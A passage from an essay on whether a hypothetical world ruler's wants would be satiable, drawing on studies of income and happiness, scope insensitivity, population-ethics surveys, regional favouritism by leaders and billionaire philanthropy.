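The bend might also come from the way people use a survey scale. Layard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how long noises lasted. On a scale from 1 to 7, their answers levelled off as the noises grew longer, but on a scale with no upper limit, the answers rose roughly in proportion to the true lengths. People might compress high levels of happiness in the same way. Layard and colleagues looked for signs of this in the German survey and estimated that correcting for it would lower η only to 1.24.

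Other methods give different numbers. Estimates based on people's choices under risk range from about 0, in a study of game shows, to more than 10, in a study of insurance purchases. Pooled estimates from several methods for Britain and the United States tend to be about 1.5 or 1.6, which would put the 99% mark at 10,000 times the baseline or less. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) warns that because nobody has an objective way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's, each approach depends on strong assumptions, which its users do not always recognise.

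None of these methods covers anyone with resources close to such a ruler's. Layard and colleagues excluded the 5% of people at each extreme of income, after allowing for characteristics such as education, and saw no clear pattern among those they excluded. Academics know little about marginal utility outside incomes of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year, after taxes and benefits, according to an article from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025). That range covers about 85% of American households but spans only a factor of ten. The Sun's output is another 22 tenfold steps up, and no law of economics requires η to stay constant over those steps.

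### Happiness among the well-off

If happiness stopped rising at some moderate income, the exact value of η would matter much less. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton seemed to have found such a point in 2010. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked Americans whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, then levelled off. But in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment.

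Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked through the disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalyzed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose happiness stopped improving at an income of about $100,000. They suggest that money does not relieve the miseries left at that point, such as bereavement or depression. For the happiest 30%, happiness climbed faster above $100,000 than below it. The 2010 survey had missed this because it used yes-or-no questions. Most well-off people gave the happiest possible answers, so their responses did not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

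If the ratings measure utility, a straight line against the logarithm of income matches the formula's prediction at η = 1. On that reading, a ruler would never have enough, and a ruler with a cheerful temperament might be especially hard to satisfy. But the researchers compared different people at one time, so they did not show how more money would affect any one of them. The effect is also small. Typical happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

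Later work extends the evidence to wealthier people. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared his large sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. The wealthy were happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the happiness gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. Newser's *When It Comes to Wealth, There's No Happiness Plateau* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed, and gives the median net worth of the wealthy people as $3 million to $8 million. That is a lot of money for one person, but very little compared with the resources of a planet.

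Other researchers disagree about whether happiness levels off. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (2013) compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within a country, and found the same straight line against the logarithm of income, with no sign of satiation. But *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, a worldwide analysis, put the turning point at $95,000 for how people judge their lives as a whole and at $60,000 to $75,000 for their day-to-day emotions. Turning points came later in richer regions, which would make sense if people judge their income partly by what those around them have. Macmillan Learning, an educational publisher, describes a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in seventeen countries in which wealth above $1 million made very little difference to happiness. According to *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and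 colleagues, earlier surveys had too few very rich respondents to show much about the top of the range.

The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because the scale stops at 100. Reported happiness rises by five points between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about four points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, someone who earned $250,000 and rated their happiness at 70 would reach 100 after just over seven more tenfold increases, at around $5 trillion a year, which is about a twentieth of what the world economy produces now. Past that point, either happiness levels off or people need a longer scale, and the surveys can't show which.

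### What people say would be enough

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would need for it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top amount would have made them the richest person in the world at the time. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some, most chose $1 million or less.

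But between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. People who value power are surely more likely to seek it, so people with unlimited wants may well be overrepresented among rulers. That makes it hard to infer a ruler's wants from those of the average citizen. However, someone who picks $100 billion may want it for influence or for a cause rather than to spend on themselves.

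Economists objected to the study by citing the economist Richard Easterlin, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity. Easterlin had used a survey that followed Americans over sixteen years to argue that new wants keep replacing those that people satisfy. If so, a person who asks for $10 million today would ask for more after getting it. Bain and Bongiorno reply in a later paper, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, that this conclusion rested on highly selective parts of the survey. The disagreement matters for a ruler because she will be living with her wealth rather than imagining it.

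People also set limits on the things they want money for. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and later 5,650 people in 27, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem. The average answers mostly fell between 70 and 80% of the maximum. In the smaller sample, more than a third of people wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness with no sadness. When people could choose any IQ, they chose about 123 on average.

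Their answers about lifespan were modest too. The median person wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally, and to 120 with a pill that kept them young. Only 29.3% of those offered the pill wanted to live forever. In places with a strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist influence, the median with the pill was 100, compared with 150 elsewhere.

Such answers probably understate what people would want if they had the choice. Hardly anyone has thought seriously about what they would do at 300, and a healthy, cheerful person of 119 would have little reason to want to die the next year. The respondents also had to name a figure in advance, whereas a ruler could put off deciding when to die year after year. Hornsey and colleagues found that richer people had slightly higher ideals for their own lives, which hints that people want more as they get richer.

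### Needs that depend on other people

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have, such as food and warmth, from needs that they can satisfy only by having more than their neighbours. He expected that within a hundred years the richer countries could meet the first kind so easily that people might work fifteen hours a week. He thought the second kind might have no limit, because the more the neighbours have, the more a person needs to surpass them.

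Incomes in rich countries have grown about as much as Keynes predicted, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. Part of the reason may be that people compete for positional goods, which they want because they are better than what others have. For example, doubling the size of everyone's house doesn't make any one house more impressive than before.

A sole ruler controls everyone else's standard of living as well as her own. If she wants the grandest palace, she can forbid anyone else to build a bigger one. She might compare herself with past conquerors, but she will have surpassed all of them before leaving Earth. So the need to outdo others, which may be limitless in a society of equals, can take few resources to satisfy in someone with no rivals. This does not hold for a small ruling group. If five people share control and each wants to own more galaxies than the other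 four, no number of galaxies will satisfy them all, and their envy may lead them to settle the whole reachable universe.

### What new technology might offer

A ruler might come to use resources in ways that nobody can today. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003 and returned to it in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do and live for once technology had solved all their practical problems. He suggests there that a very rich person might still want more, either because they care about ambitious social projects or being ahead of others, or because new goods go on sale that are worth almost any price.

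One of his examples is a series of medical treatments. The first costs a million dollars and gives five more years of perfect health, and the next costs three times as much and gives another five. Nobody facing those prices would quickly run out of uses for money. But if the price kept tripling, a ruler whose desire for more years had no limit would still gain only about 230 of them by going from the resources of one star to those of all 10²².

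Bostrom also mentions a desire for tomorrow to be better than today, which could require far more resources. A ruler who started with one star and wanted her consumption to grow by 1% a year would need all 10²² stars within about 5,100 years. By then she could have reached only a small part of the Milky Way.

But advanced technology could also reduce what a person needs. In the world Bostrom describes, people can reshape their own minds, so a ruler who grew tired of her palaces could remove the weariness instead of ordering new ones. Pleasure would then require little more than the energy to run a happy brain. Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which technology could abolish, from actual monotony, which would remain even if nobody minded it. Someone who wanted a varied life, and not just the feeling of one, might still have a use for more resources.

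The wish to live forever is harder to satisfy. Suppose the ruler becomes software. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, her mind would need only one part in 10²⁵ of one star's output. Ten billion years of starlight, if she could store it all, would run her mind for about 10³⁵ years. Someone content with a trillion years could leave nearly all of that energy to others. But no finite number of stars would be enough for someone who wants every further year as much as the last, since each star adds another 10³⁵ years. On the total view, a happy life of that length would be worth a great deal.

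She could also use the whole star at once by making her mind 10²⁵ times larger. Nobody knows whether she would enjoy it more. The speed of light also limits how far a single mind can grow. A signal takes about sixteen minutes to cross a shell of computers the width of Earth's orbit, and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A mind as large as the galaxy would need at least that long for any thought that involved all of it.

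The same limit applies to anything else she wants for her own life, since resources in other galaxies are no use to her unless they, or something made with them, can reach her. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years is for a one-way trip. A probe that had to return could go only half as far, and a sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. If she stayed in the Milky Way, no probe could ever send or bring her anything from at least seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies, however long she lived and however much she wanted. She would have a use for those galaxies only if she cared about something beyond her own experience, such as copies of herself or monuments she would never see.

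## Does concern for other people grow with their number?

A ruler who cares about other people could use galaxies she will never visit to support more of them. The president already cares about ten billion people, and if each additional ten billion mattered to her as much as the first, she would always want more stars. But a person can care sincerely about others without caring much more as their number grows, so her concern might level off long before she ran out of room for more people.

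### What people would pay for birds

The best-known experiment on this question followed the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska. Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such losses by asking people what they would pay to prevent them, and Exxon hired researchers to test whether the answers were accurate.

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Migrating waterfowl land and die in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and the survey asked what people would pay to have the ponds covered. Its three versions differed only in whether the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

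People offered $80 on average for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 every time, and the differences between the versions were not statistically reliable. Limited budgets hardly explain why the median didn't move at all, though they might explain why nobody offered a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds. Even if offers had started at zero for a single bird and risen by the same amount with each tenfold increase, the average would have gone from $80 for 2,000 birds to about $128 for 200,000.

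In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,607 people about paying for measures to limit the harm from oil spills. People who named their own price offered more to deal with small spills alone than to deal with all spills. When the researchers proposed a price instead, 34% of those asked for $1,000 agreed to pay it, although only 3% of those who named their own price went that high. People seem to have made up their answers on the spot, influenced by how the question was asked.

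Daniel Kahneman had already suspected that such valuations might ignore the extent of the damage. He later suggested that a question about dying birds makes people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that they turn their feelings about that picture into a sum of money. The number of birds isn't in the picture, so it has little effect on the answer.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, has argued that compassion may even weaken as numbers grow. People feel most for a single identifiable victim, and hearing of many victims can leave them numb. He regards this as a defect in moral feeling and thinks people need argument and institutions to correct it.

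Many environmental economists thought the bird experiment proved much less. The questionnaires also described each number as a share of all the birds on the migration route, and all the shares were small, so someone who thought in proportions would have seen little difference. The experiment nevertheless changed the field. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, recommended that surveys of this kind be required to pass a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of damage and the group shown more damage must offer more money. Defenders of the method, such as the economist Richard Carson, point to many well-designed surveys that pass. Critics reply that a survey can pass even if people will pay only slightly but detectably more for ten times the benefit. Both sides could be right, and a ruler whose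 concern grew that slowly would still be scope-insensitive in the sense that matters here.

### Mistake or preference

Each person in the malls saw only one number of birds, so no one agreed to pay the same for 2,000 as for 200,000. Some would surely have offered more for the larger number had they seen both, which would make their insensitivity a mistake they could correct. Others might have seen both numbers and still offered $25, because they wanted to do something for the birds and that was what they wanted to do. That would be a settled preference, which more information wouldn't change.

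Some insensitivity to numbers is plainly a mistake. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Bartels, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. The proportion distracted them from the number of lives, and the effect shrank when people reflected. But saving lives in danger is different from creating new ones, and the president's choice is mostly about creating them.

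### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came closer to that choice. They asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised an earlier form of this question, thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

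Few people agreed with him at first. Other groups read a different version before answering, and the researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. The figures are the percentages of people who thought the second difference was greater, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| What people read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes and nothing more | 23% | 19% |
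| The same catastrophes, but affecting zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that survivors' descendants would have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilisation scenarios made people think less about immediate deaths, though the effect of sterilisation in the American sample may be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, and they doubt that the unprompted answers reflect careful thought. This neglect looks like a mistake that a few sentences of information can often correct.

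The correction does not extend to empty galaxies, however. In the version with the better future, humanity recovers from the lesser catastrophe "to its original size" and then flourishes for a very long time. More people live in a longer future, so the answers show some concern for numbers. But nobody was asked to compare a large civilisation with a small one of the same duration, and the president's realm, with ten billion happy people for as long as the Sun lasts, is fairly similar to that future.

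Later work makes it less clear that information changes what people want done. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Some first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people, a comparison meant to show how much more was at stake in extinction. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% among the rest. But when both groups divided limited resources between preventing extinction and ordinary concerns such as healthcare and education, their priorities were practically the same.

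In another experiment, some of the 568 participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most could do the exercises, but their priorities did not differ from those of untrained participants. Coleman and colleagues think such priorities may be relatively fixed, but they also allow that people may have failed to apply the lesson to extinction, or may put those already alive first. The exercises covered deaths in disasters, not the number of lives a long future could hold, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a ruler who grasps that number.

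### Are more happy people better?

In one study from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how adding one more person would change that world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no change. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants thought creating a happy person was good, and about as good as creating an unhappy person was bad, whereas most philosophers expect people to feel that creating a happy person is neutral.

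In a second study, participants saw less value in adding a happy person to a world that already had many people. Adding one to an empty world scored 5.64, while adding one to a world of ten billion scored 4.74. The second score is still above 4, so on average participants thought the extra person made the world better.

A third study, with 789 participants, moved from single people to whole civilisations. Participants compared two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. Both would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortage of resources. In each pair, the people in both civilisations were all happy, all unhappy, or all living neutral lives. Scores above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

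| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People wanted more happy inhabitants when the numbers were small, but on average they slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1.5 million people, fewer than live in many cities today, so the president would have far exceeded that ideal without leaving Earth.

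Unlike the people in the malls, these participants saw both numbers. A general inability to grasp large numbers cannot explain their answers either, since they objected more strongly to extra unhappy people as the numbers rose. They seem to have understood that ten billion is much more than a billion, but not to have wanted the extra happy lives.

Part of this may still be a mistake. The scores for neutral civilisations fall in the same way, which suggests that people simply like civilisations of moderate size. Several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although the instructions had ruled it out. The instructions also left open whether other humans lived elsewhere, so a participant might have preferred a small civilisation without wanting fewer humans overall. In other studies in the series, people who were prompted to reflect gave more weight to total happiness. David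 Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the work, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people think.

Another survey, by the economist Dean Spears, asked participants to rank a population of "10 billion", the president's number, against one of "many more". Only 46% thought that many more excellent lives would be better than ten billion, while 69% thought that many more bad lives would be worse.

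People may start to care about numbers again once lives are long enough. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, 69% of whom preferred a population of 2 million living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. The larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. But once lives already lasted 150 years, participants began to prefer more lives over even longer ones. The president's subjects live for five hundred years, so she might come to prefer more lives too.

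Worry about suffering could have the opposite effect. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which people, on average, would create a new world only if it had at least about a hundred happy people for every unhappy one. The Center campaigns on this issue, and it notes that researchers have yet to ask people about settling space. Still, a ruler with this attitude could leave the galaxies empty because she is highly sensitive to numbers, unless her advisers could assure her that hardly anyone there would suffer.

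### What good advice could change

These studies suggest that people often neglect numbers by mistake when lives are in danger, but that their weak interest in increasing the number of happy people is at least partly a preference. The evidence for the second claim is thinner. It comes from short online surveys of ordinary people, few of whom had thought about the question before, and none of whom had the power to act on their answers.

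Excellent AI advisers could correct a ruler's false beliefs, for example that settlers would live in crowded conditions or that their ships would probably fail. They could also remind her of the long term and describe individual lives around other stars vividly enough for her to feel something for them. If she had stayed home only because of such mistakes, she would then want the galaxies settled, and the third premise would fail in her case. But if she simply doesn't want more people, they would help her keep her realm at the size she likes.

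She might also accept the argument but not act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to think that further reflection would make people's moral views easier to satisfy, so a ruler who thought hard about ethics might well conclude that keeping to one solar system was a poor use of the universe. But the people Coleman and colleagues studied did not change their priorities, even though they lowered the threshold at which they said preventing extinction should come first. A ruler could agree that 10²⁰ happy people would be far better than ten billion and still not want to create them.

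It is also not always clear what counts as correcting her. If people form their answers partly in response to the question, as the $1,000 offers suggest, the preference she expresses may depend on whether an adviser asks her about loneliness among the stars or about the joy that could exist there. She may never hear either question, because a content ruler has no particular reason to ask whether she should be content, and she can tell her advisers to drop the subject.

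### Counting in powers of ten

Suppose a ruler's concern grows with the logarithm of population, by one unit for each tenfold increase from a single person. Ten billion people are then worth 10 units to her and 10²⁰ people are worth 20, so she values a population ten billion times as large only twice as much.

She would still not be content, because the additional people matter to her as much as everyone she already has. If extinction counts as zero, she would accept any gamble that offered a better than even chance of 10²⁰ people and extinction otherwise. If the president had felt this way, she would have needed a much stronger reason than "some risk" to stay at home.

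However, she might stop expanding if every new settlement gave her more to worry about and attend to. At ten billion people per star, 10²⁰ people would occupy ten billion stars, about one in twenty of those in the Milky Way. The second star adds 0.3 units, the tenth adds about 0.05, and the forty-fourth adds slightly less than 0.01. If the worry and attention for each settlement took away 0.01 units, she would stop at 43 stars. If they took away only a millionth of a unit, she would stop at about 434,000, which is still less than 0.005% of the ten billion. But if AI systems could do all the work, she might need to give only a single order to self-replicating probes. That order would require the same worry and attention however many stars the probes settled, so she would have good reason to give it.

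A ruler who is content with ten billion people needs a flatter curve than this. Suppose each tenfold increase matters to her half as much as the one before. Her concern then has a ceiling, and at ten billion people it is within 0.1% of that ceiling. She would refuse to risk her people to gain 10²⁰ others if the chance of losing everyone were much more than one in a thousand. A curve this flat, or one that turns down, is quite plausible. The offers for birds barely rose as the number of birds grew, and the average participant in the study of civilisations liked ten billion happy people less than one billion.

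### The cost of a favoured group

A ruler might care deeply about how many people benefit, but only among her own people. If that group has a fixed size and its members' own wants are satiable, providing for it takes a fixed amount of resources. The total is the number of members multiplied by what each of them needs, so a large group makes less difference than one might expect. Providing for ten billion people takes 10¹⁰ times as much as providing for one, while about 10²² stars are within reach.

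The table gives rough estimates of the resources needed to bring every member of a group 99% of the way to the maximum benefit they can get from consumption. The estimates use the formula for diminishing returns to consumption, with two values of η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value.

| Favoured group | η = 1.26 | η = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Family of 100 | one part in 8 trillion of the Sun's output | a quarter of the Sun's output |
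| Nation of 100 million | one part in 8 million | 250,000 stars |
| Ten billion people | one part in 80,000 | 25 million stars |

At the value of η that best fits happiness surveys, the president could satisfy everyone she rules with a small fraction of one star's output. Even at η = 1.1, she would need only about one in 8,000 of the Milky Way's stars and no other galaxies. At η = 1, even a family of a hundred would always have some use for more resources.

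Groups rarely stay the same size, though. A ruler who wants her nation or faith to multiply without limit will never have enough stars. Even if a ruler doesn't care about the number, it can grow because her people want children. If the president's ten billion subjects increased by only 0.1% a year, and each star supported ten billion people, they would need every star in the Milky Way within about 26,000 years, roughly a quarter of the time light takes to cross it. To keep her people in one solar system, she would have to hold births down to the number of deaths. If people lived five hundred years, each couple could have only about two children in that time, and some of the people she loves would want more.

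## What have rulers and the very rich done with their resources?

Rulers and billionaires have had to decide what to do with far more resources than they could use themselves. Their choices are the closest thing to direct evidence on the third premise, that most plausible rulers have limited wants, because people answering surveys name only hypothetical sums. But nobody has yet controlled more than part of one planet, and most rulers have had to spend heavily just to stay in power.

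### Favours for home and kin

Economists can use satellite images of the Earth at night to measure how much leaders favour their own people. Places with more economic activity generally shine more brightly, and satellites record this even where official statistics are missing or false.

In *Regional Favoritism*, Hodler and Raschky (2014) used yearly images of 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009, and recorded where each country's leader came from. Leaders may tend to come from richer places, so they compared each region's brightness while a native led the country with its own brightness at other times, after allowing for changes that affected the whole country. They also looked at the years just before and after a native held power, in case regions that were already growing produced more leaders.

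A leader's home region became about 4% brighter at night, which corresponds to about 1% more output. In countries with weak political institutions, the gains were about 30% in light and 9% in output. Hodler and Raschky found that leaders took a few years to start favouring their home regions, that the favours grew faster after about twelve years in power, and that the benefits did not last after the leader left office.

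*Regional Favoritism* (Düben, Hodler and Raschky, 2026) confirmed the pattern with new data on more countries and years, and again found a larger effect where institutions were undemocratic. *Birthplace Favoritism Revisited* (Bora) independently reproduced the original findings. *Favoritism by the Governing Elite* (2023) found a similar effect for ministers, whose birthplaces emit about 7% more light.

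These favours move very little of a country's wealth. The average country in the 2014 study had 305 regions, so if the leader's region has an average-sized economy, a 1% gain there amounts to about 0.003% of national output, and a 9% gain to about 0.03%. The favours may cost more than the region gains, but these figures suggest that a ruler can be quite partial to his birthplace and leave nearly everything else alone. Still, the faster growth after twelve years suggests that many leaders would do more for their birthplaces if they could.

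Leaders also favour their own ethnic group. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to the homelands of ethnic groups in about 140 countries between 1992 and 2013. A homeland became 7 to 10% brighter at night when a member of the group led the country, and its output rose by about 2 to 3%. Groups whose languages were close to the leader's also benefited. The lights returned to normal within two years of power passing to another group.

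Democracy seems to curb favouritism towards a leader's birthplace more than favouritism towards a leader's ethnic group. De Luca and colleagues found ethnic favouritism in both rich and poor countries, and in both democracies and autocracies. Kenya is an exception. In *The value of democracy*, Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015) studied road building there from 1963 to 2011. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received twice as much spending on roads and five times the length of paved road, but this advantage disappeared during periods of democracy.

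Why leaders favour their own group matters more here than how much they favour it. De Luca and colleagues found evidence that leaders do so partly to win elections, though they think affection for the group probably also plays a part. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials would not need anyone's votes or loyalty. If past leaders mostly wanted support, such a ruler might do less for her group than they did. If they acted from affection, she might do much more, but a group of fixed size would still need only a small share of what she controlled.

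### Palaces, armies and the secure autocrat

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) for 32 years, spent lavishly on both himself and his remote home town, Gbadolite. Hodler and Raschky report that he built a $100 million palace complex there, along with luxury guesthouses and an airport that could take Concorde. The palace complex cost about 1% of Zaire's annual national income, which was around $10 billion in the 1980s. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Ivory Coast, built one of the largest churches in the world in his home town, Yamoussoukro. It is commonly estimated to have cost $300 million, or about 3% of one year's national income, spread over some four years of building.

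The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International has cited an estimate that Mobutu embezzled up to $5 billion in total, including what he spent on palaces. Over his 32 years in power, that is roughly 2% of national income a year. He faced few checks, but he might have taken more if there had been more to take without provoking a revolt, so the 2% may reflect his circumstances as much as his appetite.

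War has consumed far more than any palace. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that Germany put about 70% of its national income into the Second World War in 1943. But rulers usually need armies because other people have armies, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign rivals to match, though she might still spend heavily on guarding against rebellion or aliens.

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why a selfish ruler might still make a country prosper. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared a roving bandit, who takes everything because he will be gone tomorrow, with a bandit who settles down and taxes the same people year after year. The settled bandit takes only part of what people produce so that they keep working, and he pays for order and roads because he gets a share of the extra output.

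Suppose the autocrat takes a fraction *t* of national income *Y* and spends *G* on public goods such as roads and courts. He keeps *tY* − *G*, so he gains from spending another dollar if it raises national income by more than 1/*t* dollars. If he takes half, he will build any road that adds more than two dollars to national income for each dollar it costs. He won't build roads that would add only $1.50, though his subjects would be better off with them. This holds only if he expects a long reign. An autocrat who fears losing power next year behaves more like the roving bandit.

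An AI-backed ruler could expect a very long reign, but the incentive Olson describes would no longer protect her subjects. That incentive exists because people produce the income that the ruler taxes. If machines do nearly all the work, educating people or keeping them healthy adds almost nothing to that income. The ruler still has a reason to build power stations and maintain robots, but not to fund schools. Oil is a rough precedent because it brings in revenue with few workers. Hodler and Raschky found that oil money and foreign aid tended to increase regional favouritism where institutions were weak, but not where they were better.

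Subjects could still live well under such a ruler if she cared about them even slightly, because keeping them comfortable would take so little of her resources. The imaginary president is generous in this way, and she doesn't need tax revenue as an incentive.

Olson's argument has another weakness when applied to the unused galaxies. His autocrat cares about growth because he always wants more revenue. A ruler who already has everything she wants gains nothing from a larger *Y*, however secure she is. An insatiable ruler would settle other stars for her own reasons, even if no one lived there to pay taxes.

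### What billionaires give away

Billionaires don't have to spend their money on staying in power, so their choices reflect their wants more directly than rulers' choices do. Forethought put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion in 2025. A 5% return on that would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence against the theory that people devote a growing share of their resources to altruism as they get richer.

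Their wealth has since grown. According to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*, 3,428 billionaires held $20.1 trillion in 2026, up from $16.1 trillion the year before. *Billionaire Census 2026*, from Altrata, a company that tracks the wealthy, reports more billionaires but less wealth, with 3,795 people holding $15.1 trillion in 2025. The $5 trillion gap is not very surprising, since private fortunes are hard to value.

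The choice of comparison affects the result more than the choice of count. The table assumes that giving has stayed at $50 billion a year.

| What the $50 billion is compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| A 5% return on $16 trillion | 6% |
| A 5% return on $20.1 trillion | 5% |
| The $4 trillion rise in Forbes's total in one year | just over 1% |
| The whole $16 trillion | 0.3% |

Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026) reports about 400 more billionaires than the year before, so part of the $4 trillion belongs to newcomers. Existing billionaires still probably gained far more than they gave away.

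American data fit the lower figures. Fortune (2025), using Altrata's numbers, reported that US billionaires had publicly given or pledged about $185 billion over ten years, or 3.25% of the $5.7 trillion they held. That is about 0.3% of their present wealth per year, the same as the worldwide estimate.

The rich do not seem unusually stingy. Fore (2026) reports in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’* that Americans gave a record $617 billion in 2025, about 2% of the US economy. Billionaires give more than 2% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. But they need the rest far less, so if only their own wants competed with altruism, we would expect their share to exceed 2% by much more.

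Giving also varies widely around the average. A Forbes article carried by Graphic Online puts the lifetime giving of America's richest people at 4.6% of their wealth, with 40% of them having given less than 1%. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* contrasts Musk with the investor George Soros, who has given 76%. In a world with one ruler, this variation matters more than the average, because nobody else's generosity would make up for a ruler who gave little.

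### Death, family and control

Figures for annual giving leave out bequests. Many billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills, so some of their largest gifts may still be to come. According to Fortune, only nine of the 256 signatories had kept the promise after fifteen years, while the wealth of the original American signatories had risen by 166% after inflation. Most signatories are still alive, so they have not broken the promise, but a ruler whose life could be prolonged indefinitely might never reach the point at which she planned to give.

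Billionaires' families stand to receive much more than charities do. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports Altrata's forecast that billionaires will pass $6.6 trillion to spouses and children over the next ten years. At the present rate, they would give away about $0.5 trillion in that time. About 5,000 heirs would receive an average of $1.3 billion each, well beyond what most people could use personally. This suggests that parochial concern, such as concern for family, can take up a large fortune even when nobody needs the money.

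The figures also include wealth that is not held as cash. Musk's fortune, which City AM puts at $839 billion, is mostly shares in companies he runs. If he gave most of them away, he could lose the power to decide whether those companies build rockets, cars or AI. Someone who cares about what his company is doing may therefore give little to charity while devoting nearly all his wealth to a cause. He may also simply enjoy being in charge, and his donations would look the same either way.

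Luxury spending can't account for much of billionaires' money. At a 5% return, the average billionaire on the Forbes list would receive nearly $300 million a year, which is hard to spend without buying things that hold their value. Some of the return goes into sports teams, which Fortune (2026) describes as both trophies and investments, and most of it stays invested.

This is fairly good evidence that the very rich reach a limit in what they spend on themselves, but much weaker evidence that they are content. Someone who leaves money invested can decide later what to use it for. Many billionaires keep working to increase fortunes they could never spend on themselves, perhaps out of habit, to outdo other billionaires, or because they have plans that need more money. A ruler with no rivals to outdo could still have such plans.

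### Rulers with a mission

Some of the most destructive rulers in history mainly wanted to remake the world according to a doctrine, rather than to gain comfort or favours for their relatives. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty combined with a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them" and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism among the major causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These classifications involve a good deal of judgement, as the essay acknowledges, but few historians would explain Hitler's war or Mao's campaigns by a desire for luxury.

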